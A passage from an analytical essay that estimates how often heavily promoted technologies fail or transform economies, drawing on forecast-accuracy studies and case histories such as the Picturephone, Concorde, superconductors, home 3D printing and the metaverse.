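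*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found a similar overall rate with a more lenient rule, which also counted predictions that were on their way to coming true. Fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in that period met this rule, although at least 35 years or so had passed. People with technical expertise did hardly better than people without it.

Wise also found that predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Someone might correctly foresee that a machine will work and still be wrong about what it will do to cities or jobs. Claims that a technology will be transformative are predictions about its effects, so the overall accuracy rate for technological forecasts probably overstates how often such claims are right.

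### Predictions that a technology would sell

In 1986 Schnaars and Conrad Berenson published a review of growth markets that the business press had forecast, and Schnaars returned to the subject in *Megamistakes*. He concluded that most such forecasts, especially for technological products, are "grossly optimistic". That puts the failure rate above half, judged by whether sales grew as forecast.

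One of Schnaars's examples is the picturephone, a telephone with a screen that AT&T showed at the 1964 World's Fair in New York. Forecasters expected 100,000 to be in use by 1975. In 1969 the Institute for the Future, in a study for AT&T, predicted 3 million in the United States by 1985, with revenues of $5 billion. Very few customers paid for the service. Schnaars attributed this partly to the price, but more to a benefit he considered "essentially unwanted", because people rarely need to see each other on a routine call.

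People now make video calls from laptops, which may cast doubt on that diagnosis. The collection of passages from *Megamistakes* lists two more failures that later came back in another form. Computerphones, which combined a personal computer with a telephone, flopped in the 1980s but resemble today's smartphones, and the web took over services that videotex had offered, such as banking from home. Schnaars was right that the forecasts had failed, since they named particular products, dates and sums of money. The later success of smartphones would not have helped an investor who bought shares because of those forecasts. But 1989 was too early to judge whether the underlying ideas had a future.

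Forecasts from the same period also tend to fail together. *Back to the Future Again*, a review of Schnaars's book, lists predictions from American business magazines in the 1960s, including underwater farms and hotels, homes with robot servants, and a virtual end to tooth decay in the 1970s. Schnaars found that experts were nearly unanimous in this optimism. A researcher can learn much less from a hundred forecasts that reflect the same optimism than from a hundred independent ones.

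Computing was again the exception. Schnaars wrote that it was the only industry in which such dazzling predictions had consistently come true. In 1962 the computer pioneer John Mauchly predicted that businessmen would be carrying personal computers in their pockets by the 1980s, which was roughly right, although the computers fit in a briefcase rather than a pocket. Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho later read what people had published about computers between the mid-1940s and 1964. According to the abstract on the IT History Society's website, they concluded that the only period in which experts failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives was before 1950.

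Three separate lines of work have found that forecasts about computing did unusually well. That record is for forecasts about the industry as a whole and the capability of its machines. Individual computing products, such as computerphones and videotex, did much worse. That may be why the success rate on Gartner's charts, which mostly cover information technology, is far below 80%.

Jeffrey Funk recalls in *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019) that in 2001 the US National Science Foundation expected nanotechnology to be worth $1 trillion by 2015. When he was writing, the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most hyped nanotechnologies, was far below $5 billion, less than half of 1% of the forecast. The comparison is a little unfair, because the forecast covered the whole field, and a generous definition of nanotechnology could include ordinary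 microchips. With a broad enough definition the forecast might even have come true, but largely because of microchips.

Business forecasts do much better over short periods. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* examined the magazine's annual predictions for five industries and found that 80% correctly predicted the general direction in which an industry would move over the next year. Predicting direction is an easy test, since random guesses would be right about half the time. The forecasts also looked only a year ahead and covered industries that already had customers.

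### Predictions that a technology would change lives

The magazine MIT Technology Review has published a list of ten breakthrough technologies almost every year since 2001. Duarte and Zhang, in *techno-optimism and the flop*, write that the criteria are open to interpretation apart from one constant question, whether a technology could "change our lives". The public radio station WRVO (2025) describes the editors' aim as predicting which emerging technologies will have the most impact that year. These are quite different standards, and both are hard to apply. The 2025 list includes the Vera Rubin telescope, a food supplement that makes cows burp less, and generative AI search. The telescope could meet all its designers' hopes and still change very few lives outside astronomy.

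In 2021 the magazine looked back at its first list. According to a column in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk*, brain-machine interfaces and flexible transistors had been busts, while data mining and natural language processing, the field behind today's chatbots, had thrived. If those verdicts are right and each of the other six entries could have either succeeded or failed, between 20% and 80% of the list succeeded. The column also says that brain-machine interfaces were in much the same state as in 2001 but were "still relevant", so it may be too early to count them as a failure.

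Funk is much harsher about the magazine. He writes that forecasts in Technology Review and Scientific American have either not come true or have named essentially the same technologies each year under different names. If he is right, twenty-four lists of ten contain fewer than 240 different technologies, and anyone counting them would have the same trouble with labels as on Gartner's charts.

Funk and the magazine probably also define success differently. Funk looks for sales and profits, so data mining might disappoint him, since a technique that thousands of companies use inside other products needn't have a large market of its own. Editors reviewing their own choices have an obvious reason to judge them generously.

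Futurists may report much higher success rates when they grade their own predictions. Hines reports a success rate of about 67% for himself and his colleagues, and the same for Ed Cornish, an editor of *The Futurist* magazine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were exactly right and only 3% wrong, but Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* puts his success rate at 7%. Luu may have graded different predictions or graded harshly, but self-assessed rates like these shouldn't be included in a base rate.

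### Research findings that promised new treatments

Medical lists are the easiest of these to check, because trials and licences leave a public record. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) identified 101 articles in six major basic-science journals from 1979 to 1983 that clearly claimed a new way to treat or prevent disease. It then traced what had happened to each by October 2002.

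By then, 27 of the 101 findings had at least one published randomised trial, and 19 of those had at least one with a favourable result. Five of the 101 (about 5%) had been licensed for clinical use, and doctors were using only one (about 1%) extensively for its licensed purpose. If the 101 were a random sample of such claims, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11% for licensing, and from nearly zero to about 5% for wide use.

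Most of the failures happened early. Of the 101 findings, 74 had no published randomised trial, while eight had trials without a favourable result. "Failure" in this cohort therefore rarely means that doctors tried the treatment and it didn't work. Some of the 74 may have been proved wrong by further laboratory work, and others may have lacked funding for a trial.

The study also helps show how long to wait before judging that a technology has failed. A finding that had not led to a published study in humans within 10 to 12 years was unlikely ever to do so. The study allowed 19 to 23 years, so most of the findings that had not reached that stage probably never will. No one has shown that the same limit applies outside medicine, and the fax machine, which took about 20 years to take off, suggests that it doesn't.

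The strongest predictor of testing in patients was industry involvement. When an author had ties to a company, clinical testing began about eight times as fast (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Companies may have sped up the work, or they may have chosen the findings that already looked most workable. This result applies only to reaching a trial. Five treatments were licensed, one of them in wide use, which is too few to say much about what predicts success.

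### The saying that 80 or 90 per cent of innovations fail

The failure rate people quote most often doesn't come from any of these cohorts. Westworth repeats two versions of it in *Four fallacies that can make your idea fail*. One is that 95% of the 30,000 new consumer products launched each year fail, which he attributes to the business scholar Clayton Christensen. The other, from the research firm Nielsen, is 85%. He also mentions a much lower figure, 39%, from George Castellion and Stephen Markham.

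Castellion and Markham (2013), in *Perspective*, call the claim that 80% or more of new products fail a persistent myth. They write that empirical studies since 1977 have found failure rates of 40% or less. They attribute the myth's persistence partly to *argumentum ad populum*, the fallacy of accepting a claim because everyone seems to believe it, and partly to self-interest. A consultant who sells a method for launching products would benefit if clients believed that nearly all launches fail.

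Some of the confusion may come from measuring failures against different totals. Suppose a company starts 100 projects, cancels 67 and launches 33. If 40% of the launched products fail, about 20 succeed. The company can truthfully report a failure rate of 40% of launches or 80% of projects. Someone who hears "80% of innovations fail" can't tell which total was used.

Here too, the failure rate depends on how success is defined. LanPDT's *Why New Products Fail & How Success Is Measured* accepts a failure rate of 30–40% for products that reach the market. But it also cites a study of nearly 9,000 new items at a large American retailer, of which only about 40% were still on sale three years later. If leaving the shelves counts as failing, the failure rate was about 60%, but that would include a seasonal flavour that sold well and was then replaced by another. Early sales aren't always a good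 sign either. *Harbingers of Failure* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2015) found that certain customers systematically buy new products that flop, so a product that sells well to them is more likely to fail.

The folk figure of 95% is a reminder that people can exaggerate any number about failed technologies as they repeat it, as they did with Mullany's. The 39% figure has better evidence behind it, but it is a rate for new products in general. Many of these are variations on things people already buy, such as a new shampoo, which doesn't need new infrastructure and isn't expected to change the economy.

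### Why the rates differ

| Source | What was on the list | What counted as success | Waiting time | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Eight judges' average mark was 2 or lower | 33 years | About 45% |
| Hines | The same 100 | One grader thought it had clearly happened | 33 years | 49%, or 74% with near misses |
| Wise | Americans' predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | About 35 years or more | Under half |
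| Schnaars, in *quote dump for megamistakes* | Growth forecasts, mostly for technological products | Market grew roughly as forecast | Varies | Under half |
| 3M Health Information Systems | Technology Review's ten choices for 2001 | Field had thrived | 20 years | Between 20% and 80% |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | 101 promising research findings | Licensed treatment, or treatment in wide use | 19–23 years | 5%, or 1% |
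| Castellion and Markham | New products | Varies by study | Varies by study | 60% or more |
| LanPDT | Nearly 9,000 new retail items | Still on sale | 3 years | About 40% |

The medical study best shows how much a stricter rule lowers the success rate, because it applies different rules to the same findings over the same waiting time. The success rate is 27% if a randomised trial is enough, 5% if the treatment must be licensed and 1% if doctors must be using it widely. The gap between the medical findings and Kahn and Wiener's innovations would be much smaller if both were judged by the same rule. Many of the 45 forecasts that passed Albright's rule needed only to have happened, and a laboratory finding that led to a working treatment would pass on that basis too.

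The measured failure rate can rise or fall as more time passes, depending on how success is defined. If a technology succeeds by ever coming into use, extra years can only add successes, as they did for the fax machine in 1987. If it must still be in use, extra years can also remove successes. A retailer dropped most of its new items within three years, but three years would have been far too short to judge the picturephone. The claim that AI will stay in use depends on the second definition, so it gets harder to meet the longer the period it covers.

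Much of the remaining difference in failure rates probably comes from the kind of entry on each list. A laboratory finding still has to pass nearly every stage of development, including tests on people. A product already on sale has passed its maker's own scrutiny, so one would expect it to do better. Forecasts fall somewhere between the two, depending on whether the forecaster was describing something that already worked. Several of Kahn and Wiener's worst failures were things nobody managed to build, such as human hibernation, so they are weak evidence about the prospects of a technology that millions of people already use.

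Allowing for these caveats, the forecasts by futurists and business writers are consistent with the Gartner evidence. About 55% of the items on Kahn and Wiener's list failed, which is in the middle of the 30% to 80% range for Gartner's entries, even though the list had different compilers and covered a different period and a wider range of fields. The match is only rough, because Albright asked whether innovations had happened, while The Economist asked whether people had widely adopted them.

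Technology Review's breakthroughs promise something most like transformation, since the editors choose them for their potential to change lives. Forecasts of growth markets come next, because they at least concern economic effects. But these two lists also have the vaguest results. The medical cohort has much better data and a demanding standard for success, but a drug can be widely used without visibly affecting the economy. New consumer products are the least similar to claims of transformation.

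The graders did not ask whether any entry had come to matter as much as electricity or had changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution. The success rates in the table are therefore only upper limits for claims of that size, and the true rates are probably much lower. Direct satellite broadcasting, for example, was among the best-rated of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, but for most households it mainly meant more television channels.

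## Why were heavily promoted technologies abandoned?

A count of failed technologies doesn't show why each one failed. It can include both a telephone that few people wanted and a pesticide that governments banned after farmers had used it widely, though the two failed for nearly opposite reasons. Histories of particular technologies give those reasons.

The environmental scientist Vaclav Smil, in *Invention and Innovation* (2023), sorts failed inventions into three groups. The first went from welcome to undesirable, such as leaded petrol, DDT and the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer. Promoters expected the second group (airships, nuclear fission and supersonic flight) to dominate, but they didn't. People are still waiting for the third, which includes travel through near-vacuum tubes (the hyperloop) and controlled nuclear fusion. Physics World's review of the book, *Exercising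 caution in the face of techno optimism*, calls the failures infamous. Smil chose these inventions because they had failed, so they can't show how often inventions fail.

Each group is hard to classify in a simple count. Leaded petrol fuelled most of the world's cars for decades, so it counts as a success if the test is whether a technology ever came into wide use, but as a failure if the test is whether people still use it. Neither test measures the harm it did by poisoning people. Nuclear reactors supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, which is wide use by any ordinary standard but far less than their promoters expected in the 1950s. Fusion is still being developed, so any verdict on it is provisional.

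Supersonic flight is one of Smil's own examples. The Picturephone, high-temperature superconductors, home 3D printing and the metaverse fit his groups less well, and they failed in different ways.

### The Picturephone

One of Schnaars's failed forecasts was the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, made claims for it that would have put it on the scale of electricity. In 1969 Julius Molnar, executive vice president of AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, compared the device with Alexander Graham Bell's telephone in an essay in the labs' *The Picture of the Future*. He predicted that it would displace existing means of communication before the turn of the century, and he expected it to make many trips unnecessary, reduce the need for dense cities and perhaps end traffic jams.

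AT&T expected subscribers to grow from the 100,000 forecast for 1975 to a million by 1980, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. Business Insider's *A 1964 experiment almost created the internet* also reports a goal of 12 million by 2000.

AT&T began commercial Picturephone service in Pittsburgh in July 1970 with 38 sets at eight companies. The city had 33 sets a year later and five by July 1974. Nationally, the number of customers peaked at 453 in early 1973, less than half of one per cent of the forecast for 1975. BizTech (2017) repeats an estimate that AT&T spent about half a billion dollars on research and development between 1966 and 1973, which is more than $1 million for each customer at the peak.

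People who have studied the Picturephone disagree about why it failed. AT&T, in an account quoted by BizTech, blamed "huge costs". The first set cost a company $160 a month, and each line needed three pairs of wires instead of one, with an amplifier every mile. A. Michael Noll, who had worked at AT&T, called the service a market failure but the technology an impressive success in his 1992 article *Anatomy of a failure*. He is quoted in NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* as saying that the reasons "had little to do with either technology or cost". He thought people didn't want it. When he polled lecture audiences, some people wanted to see the other person on a call, very few wanted to be seen, and a number said they would pay extra not to have video.

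AT&T came close to testing the two explanations when it cut the monthly charge from $160 to $75 and included more free minutes. The service still shrank. This favours Noll, though not decisively, because a Picturephone at any price was useful only if the other party had one too. With 33 sets in Pittsburgh and no long-distance service, each owner could reach only 32 others, and an ordinary telephone with that reach would have struggled as well.

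The trial users had more practical complaints. NYU Poly Archives' *The Echo of Innovation* quotes one whose colleagues had trouble when each side had tables of statistics that the other lacked, and another who worried about discussing sensitive material. Bunk's *A Prehistory of Zoom*, drawing on research by the communications scholar Hannah Spaulding, describes privacy concerns and pressure on women over how they and their homes would look.

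Noll was wrong when he wrote in 1992 that there was no need for face-to-face telecommunication. Once laptops and phones had cameras and an internet connection anyway, video calls cost almost nothing extra and could reach nearly everyone. Most plausibly, people had a mild wish to see each other, but not enough to pay for special equipment that few others owned.

### Supersonic passenger flight

In 1962 the British and French governments agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. President Kennedy announced an American competitor the following year, and the US aviation regulator later expected a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Boeing designed its 747 so that airlines could convert it into a freighter once passengers had moved to faster aircraft.

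By the late 1960s airlines held more than 70 options to buy Concorde. The British and French governments had expected its development to cost well under £200 million, but they spent more than £1 billion. Only 14 aircraft entered regular service, split between British Airways and Air France. British Airways carried about 2.5 million passengers on Concorde between 1976 and 2003, or some 90,000 a year, about as many as Heathrow handled in half a day by 2003. Congress stopped paying for the American supersonic airliner in 1971, after the government had spent roughly $1 billion on it, and it never flew.

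Noise and cost held back supersonic airliners. An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a boom that is heard on the ground along its path, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which ruled out coast-to-coast routes. Concorde carried about 100 people and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a 747, which entered service in 1970 and kept getting cheaper to fly per seat.

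Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, after comparing its cost per seat with a jumbo jet's. Popular accounts often blame the oil crisis, but oil prices didn't jump until nine months later, which made the comparison worse. The American ban on supersonic flight over land also took effect after the airlines withdrew, though they could see it coming.

The US ban on supersonic flight over land may end. In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound, and that June President Trump ordered the regulator to lift the ban, though lifting it would not reduce the amount of fuel supersonic aircraft burn.

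### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, but only when it is very cold. The superconductors that engineers used before 1986 had to be cooled with expensive liquid helium, at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C). In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's Zurich laboratory, found a ceramic that became superconducting at around 35 kelvin. Early in 1987 a team led by Paul Chu and Maw-Kuen Wu found one that did so at 93 kelvin. It could be cooled with cheap liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin.

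The promises that followed included power lines that lose no electricity, levitating trains and much faster computers. *Time* put superconductors on its cover, and President Reagan told a conference in July 1987 that they had brought the country to the threshold of a new age. By 1990 the US government was spending roughly $130 million a year on the research.

High-temperature superconductivity was a real discovery that won Bednorz and Müller a Nobel Prize within a year, but the materials were hard to manufacture. They are brittle ceramics made of tiny crystals, and current passes poorly from one crystal to the next unless they line up almost perfectly. Makers eventually learned to grow a thin, well-aligned layer on a metal tape, but the process is slow and costly. Engineers compare conductors by the price of carrying 1,000 amperes over one metre. By this measure, a tape that costs $30 a metre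 and carries 200 amperes costs $150, while copper costs about $20 and needs no refrigeration.

Utilities have installed a few superconducting cables, mostly with government help, including one of about 600 metres on Long Island in 2008. Hospital scanners still use the older, helium-cooled wire. The most promising new customers are companies building fusion reactors, which need very strong magnets, and a team from MIT and Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested a large magnet made from the tape in 2021. The tape has yet to deliver what was promised, and much of its growth now depends on fusion, which is on Smil's list of inventions people are waiting for.

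### 3D printing at home

A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers, usually of melted plastic. Industry had used these machines since the 1980s. Home versions became fashionable around 2012, when Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, published *Makers: The New Industrial Revolution*. Promoters said households would make things instead of buying them.

MakerBot, a Brooklyn company founded in 2009, was the favourite among makers of home 3D printers. Stratasys, a maker of industrial printers, bought it in 2013 for $403 million in shares, or over $18,000 for each of the roughly 22,000 machines MakerBot had sold. Shares in 3D Systems, a competitor, peaked in January 2014 and lost about 90% of their value over the next two years. 3D Systems stopped making its Cube home printer at the end of 2015. MakerBot's total sales reached 100,000 in 2016, the year it handed its manufacturing to a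 contractor.

People who bought a home 3D printer also needed digital designs. Most couldn't draw in three dimensions, so they depended on files that other people had posted online. Prints took hours and often failed partway through. A replacement knob or toy from a shop was usually cheaper and better, and home delivery was getting faster. Engineers and hobbyists, who had the skills and a steady supply of things to make, liked the machines throughout.

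After 2016, Chinese firms, particularly Creality and later Bambu Lab, brought out far more reliable printers, and by 2026 a good one cost under $300. When Creality applied to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2025, it reported selling 4.4 million consumer printers between 2020 and 2024 and put its share of the world market at about 28%. If both figures are right, the whole industry sold nearly 16 million in five years, more than 150 times MakerBot's total in its first seven years. That is still fewer than one printer for every hundred households in the world, and some went to schools, small workshops and repeat buyers. Home 3D printing has become a healthy hobby business, but most households still buy parts such as knobs instead of printing them.

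### The metaverse

The metaverse was meant to be a set of connected virtual places where people would meet, work and shop, usually wearing a headset. In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta to pursue the idea. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hoped that within a decade the metaverse would reach a billion people and host hundreds of billions of dollars of digital commerce. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2022 that the metaverse could generate up to $5 trillion in value by 2030.

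Reality Labs, the Meta division responsible for virtual worlds, reported operating losses that rose every year, from $10.2 billion in 2021 to $19.2 billion in 2025, and totaled about $77 billion. Its revenue in 2025 was about $2.2 billion. The division also makes smart glasses and does long-range research, so the total loss overstates what Meta spent on virtual worlds.

The metaverse attracted far fewer users than expected. Meta had wanted 500,000 people a month in Horizon Worlds, its main virtual world, by the end of 2022. That October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing internal documents, that Meta had cut the goal to 280,000 and had fewer than 200,000 monthly users. Microsoft and Disney closed metaverse projects in spring 2023. In January 2026, Meta cut about 1,500 jobs at Reality Labs, roughly a tenth of the division, and shut several studios that made virtual-reality games.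 Zuckerberg told investors that month that he expected the division's losses to peak in 2026.

People found little to do in Horizon Worlds that they couldn't do more comfortably on a phone. Price doesn't explain much of why they abandoned it, since entry was free and Meta launched its Quest 2 headset at $299. The original vision of the metaverse also needed common standards, so that someone could carry an avatar and belongings from one company's world to another's. In June 2022, companies set up a forum to discuss such standards, but the worlds stayed separate.

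Strictly speaking, neither forecast has failed yet, since Zuckerberg gave himself until 2031 and McKinsey's date is 2030. Roblox, an online platform where people build and visit one another's virtual worlds, reported about 150 million daily users in late 2025, which could be seen as a large share of the promised billion if Roblox counts as part of the metaverse. But most of those users are playing games on a flat screen, and Roblox was already popular before Facebook changed its name.

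### What stopped them

| Cause | Where it mattered most | Where it also contributed | Could people see it during the hype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost that never fell far enough | Superconductors | Picturephone, Concorde | Yes, but not how long it would last |
| A rival that improved faster | Concorde, against the jumbo jet | Superconductors, home 3D printing | Partly |
| Missing complements or standards | Home 3D printing | Picturephone, metaverse | Yes |
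| Weak demand | Metaverse, Picturephone | Home 3D printing | Once customers could buy it |
| Regulation or public opposition | Supersonic flight | None of the others | Yes, from the mid-1960s |

These causes overlap, and weak demand overlaps with all the others. Almost anything would find customers if it were cheap and convenient enough, so "nobody wanted it" usually means that nobody wanted it at that price and in that form. Separating demand from cost requires changing the price and seeing how sales respond. AT&T did that with the Picturephone, and Meta in effect did it by selling headsets cheaply, so the evidence of weak demand is stronger for the Picturephone and the metaverse than for Concorde. British Airways filled many of its Concorde seats at very high fares, but too few people would pay those fares to support hundreds of aircraft.

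A missing complement can also look like weak demand. Complements are the other things a product needs to be useful, such as designs for a 3D printer or other subscribers for a Picturephone. People in 1970 had little use for a Picturephone that could reach only 32 offices in Pittsburgh, which could have been mistaken for a lack of interest in video calls. When the complement arrives, demand can grow quickly, as it did for video calls. This is the main reason a diagnosis of weak demand often later proves wrong, as Schnaars's and Noll's did for the Picturephone.

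Regulation was decisive in only one of the five cases, and even there cost alone would probably have led to abandonment. Regulation mattered more in Smil's first group, where governments removed products that had already succeeded commercially. A list of technologies that never caught on will contain few banned products, because regulators seldom ban something that hardly anyone uses.

### Which problems were visible at the time

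Most of the problems were visible early. AT&T opened its first public Picturephone booths in 1964, six years before the Pittsburgh launch. Calls cost $16 to $27 for three minutes, and the booths attracted 71 customers in six months, according to Business Insider. Also in 1964, the American government flew military jets over Oklahoma City to produce more than 1,200 sonic booms in six months, and about a quarter of the residents it surveyed said they couldn't live with eight booms a day. In 1988, physicists at IBM showed that misaligned crystals severely obstruct the current in the new superconductors.

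The promoters often had this information and discounted it. Molnar acknowledged in 1969 that most people who first saw a Picturephone worried about how they would look on the screen, but he called this reaction natural and said it wore off with use. His evidence came from regular users at Bell Labs and AT&T's headquarters, who were hardly typical customers. Bell Labs also described users' acceptance as "enthusiastic" in a 41-set trial then under way at the electrical company Westinghouse, but Westinghouse wasn't deciding whether to pay the full commercial price. Noll concluded from his years at AT&T that once top management has committed to a product, market researchers will report only the good news.

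Meta's managers seem to have been franker with each other than in public. In an internal memo that leaked in October 2022, the executive in charge of Horizon Worlds complained that its own staff weren't using it much. Spending still rose for at least three more years.

A careful observer might not have been able to spot these failures in advance, because many successful technologies had the same faults early on. The fax machines of 1968, like the Picturephone, were expensive and slow, and had few other machines to connect to. Motorola's first handheld mobile phone cost $3,995 in 1983. Suppose that eight in ten technologies that later failed were too expensive at first, and that seven in ten that later succeeded were too. Learning that a new technology is too expensive would then barely change the estimate of its chances. A history of failures can supply only the first of those two numbers.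 To get the second, someone would need to study the early years of successful technologies in the same way.

Falling use by paying customers is probably better evidence that a technology will be abandoned than any early fault, because successful technologies rarely lose users in their first few years on sale. The number of Picturephone sets in Pittsburgh fell from 38 to 33 to five. Falling use would not have given warning about home 3D printing, however. MakerBot's sales were growing quickly when the share prices of the printer companies peaked, but there were far fewer customers left to find than investors supposed.

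### Whose failure, and when

Historians of technology have a more basic objection, that "failure" may not be a property of a technology at all. Hans-Joachim Braun, who introduced a set of journal articles on failed innovations in 1992, pointed out that different groups judge success by very different criteria. Gooday went further in a 1998 article, *Re-writing the "book of blots"*, arguing that people judge a technology a failure by social criteria, and that others can always revise that judgment later. In his view, any failure lies in how people use the technology, and especially in their expectations, skills and resources.

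Whether home 3D printing failed depends on the standard used. The same printer could disappoint someone who couldn't design anything and work well for a mechanical engineer. People who say it failed are judging it by the average household, because that is the customer promoters talked about. An investor who bought 3D Systems shares in January 2014 would judge it by the share price, and Creality, which makes printers, would judge it by sales.

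Verdicts on technologies also change over time, as they did for the fax machine. An *Invention & Technology* article written some time after 2000 called the Picturephone an elaborate solution in search of a problem and predicted that simulated eye contact would never be close enough to the real thing. Young (2020), in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*, described it during the pandemic, when people were holding board meetings and children's play dates by video. A Carnegie Mellon researcher told her that it had "planted the seeds of what was possible" despite failing commercially. *Ingenious misses*, an article on flops in Schaeffler's company magazine, says that the idea failed "initially".

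NYU Poly Archives' *Illusion of Failure* quotes the historian Kenneth Lipartito, who wrote *Picturephone and the information age: The social meaning of failure* (2003), as saying that when a bold project fails, "others continue along the same road." The Picturephone's history partly supports this. Bell Labs designed the Picturephone network to carry computer data as well as faces, and its engineers worked on compressing video decades before anyone used Zoom. But Zoom and FaceTime might well have appeared even if AT&T had never sold a Picturephone, because they needed cheap cameras, broadband and better compression, most of which other people developed for other reasons.

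David Edgerton's objection bears more directly on claims of transformation. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argued that historians pay too much attention to when things were invented and too little to what people use, and that a technology's importance depends on how much better it is than the next best alternative. Concorde saved a transatlantic passenger about four hours compared with a jumbo jet, and its whole contribution was that saving less the extra cost. By this test, a technology can be in use everywhere and still matter little if something almost as good was available, so adoption counts don't measure a technology's importance.

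The German historian Reinhold Bauer offers a tighter definition in *Von Wasserwerfern und Mikrowellen* (2006). He says a failed innovation must have been introduced and then disappeared without earning back the capital invested in it. A failure rate based on this definition would leave out ideas that never left the laboratory, including cancelled projects.

Bauer nevertheless maintains that failure is the norm and success the exception. Others agree, although they tend to define failure more loosely. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Coopersmith counts late delivery and poor economics as failure along with collapse, and by that standard Concorde had already failed when it entered passenger service. The semiotician Bernard Darras says in a CNRS News article about a French project to catalogue abandoned innovations that industry expects seven to nine innovations in ten to fail. His figure describes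 an expectation and isn't based on a list of cases, so it resembles the 80% figure that Castellion and Markham traced to repetition. Historians can show that failure is common more easily than they can estimate its rate.

Historians also haven't produced much of a count of all promoted technologies, which we would need to calculate how often they fail. Bauer (2013), in *Failed innovations*, recalls that Howard Mumford Jones asked historians in 1959 to study failures more intensively, because a history of successes alone gives a distorted picture. Bauer (2021), in *Verborgene Flops*, wrote that half a century of such appeals hadn't helped very much.

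A success rule fixed in advance answers part of Braun's and Gooday's objection, because it specifies whose promise is being tested and by what date. The Picturephone clearly failed under the rule "100,000 subscribers by 1975" and clearly succeeded under the rule "most people in rich countries make video calls by 2020." Both verdicts can be right because the rules test different outcomes.

Even when one definition of failure is applied consistently, the failure rate among these five technologies depends heavily on which definition is chosen. Measured against their promoters' claims, the Picturephone, supersonic flight, superconductors and home 3D printing all faded, and the metaverse is far behind schedule, so the rate is close to five in five. By Bauer's definition, the rate is two in five, because only the Picturephone and Concorde clearly failed. Companies still sell superconducting tape,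 home printers and headsets. The higher figure is more useful to an investor deciding whether to believe a promoter, and the lower one to an engineer wondering whether a technology will still exist in 20 years.

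## How often does a hyped technology become transformative?

Most of the counts so far measure whether people came to use a technology. Few of Gartner's entries could have transformed an economy even if they had succeeded. The 2005 chart included corporate blogging and XBRL, the format for company accounts, and nobody expected either to rival electricity. Both belong in a count of technologies that lasted, but including them in a count of technologies that transformed the economy only adds irrelevant failures. That count should include only technologies that credible people promoted as transformative.

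### Gartner's "transformational" entries

Gartner's ratings look like a way to identify those technologies. Gartner supplies a Priority Matrix with each hype cycle. According to CMSWire, this grid shows the benefit Gartner expects from each technology (transformational, high, moderate or low) and the expected time to mainstream adoption, from less than two years to more than ten. One could look up what became of every entry that Gartner rated transformational in 2005.

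The best-known counts, by Mullany and The Economist, pooled the entries whatever their rating, so neither shows how the ones rated transformational fared. Mullany recalls in his article, which Machine Learning Times reprinted, that he wrote it because a quick Google search for a general retrospective in 2016 turned up nothing useful.

Even a follow-up of the entries rated transformational would not give a base rate for changing the economy, because Gartner gives that rating to some quite narrow things. *Hype Cycle for ITSM, 2026* (Laske, Shetty and Matchett, 2026) covers the tools that companies use to run their IT help desks and fix faults. One entry rated transformational is "agent-centric I&O", which means organising a company's IT infrastructure and operations so that AI agents can make some of the decisions. Between 1% and 5% of its target audience had adopted it. Gartner's analyst expects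 AI agents to disrupt IT departments more than anything since the cloud. Even if he is right, those departments could change completely with little effect on the rest of the economy.

The ratings also describe how much a technology would help if it worked, and are of little use in predicting whether it will. Laske and colleagues list a tool that would read office chat and turn complaints into support tickets. Gartner rates its benefit as high, although no software vendor has a working version. The tool is supposed to feed a "collaborative support hub", which dropped off the same chart that year because interest in it had fallen.

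### Counting the successes

In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar attribute the West's long-run growth to technological revolutions over the past 10,000 years. They list 24 general-purpose technologies that changed whole economies, starting with the domestication of plants. Seven date from the twentieth century: the motor vehicle, the aeroplane, mass production, the computer, lean production (Toyota's method of manufacturing with little waste or stock), the internet and biotechnology.

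The list overcounts technologies that matter as much as electricity. In a later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey explain that they define these technologies by their technical characteristics, not their effects on the whole economy. They also accept that some marginal cases will stay uncertain. The list can therefore include both lean production and electricity without implying that they had similar effects.

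The last of the 24 technologies is nanotechnology, which Lipsey and colleagues included because of what they expected it to do in the twenty-first century. When Funk checked in 2019, sales of its most hyped products were far below the forecast for the field. Nanotechnology's place on the list is therefore a prediction, and a researcher using the list as the numerator of a success rate should leave it out.

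Mass production and lean production probably don't belong among the successes either, because they are ways of organising work, while the technologies in the denominator are mostly things people hoped to build and sell. Excluding them leaves five successes for the twentieth century.

### Counting the candidates

The denominator is harder to find because it includes technologies that people once expected to be transformative and have since mostly forgotten. A few are still easy to recall. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity too cheap to meter. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck argued in *The Fifth Generation* that computers that processed knowledge, with expert systems as the leading example, would become the new source of national wealth. In 2001 Dean Kamen said that his Segway scooter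 would be to the car what the car had been to the horse and buggy.

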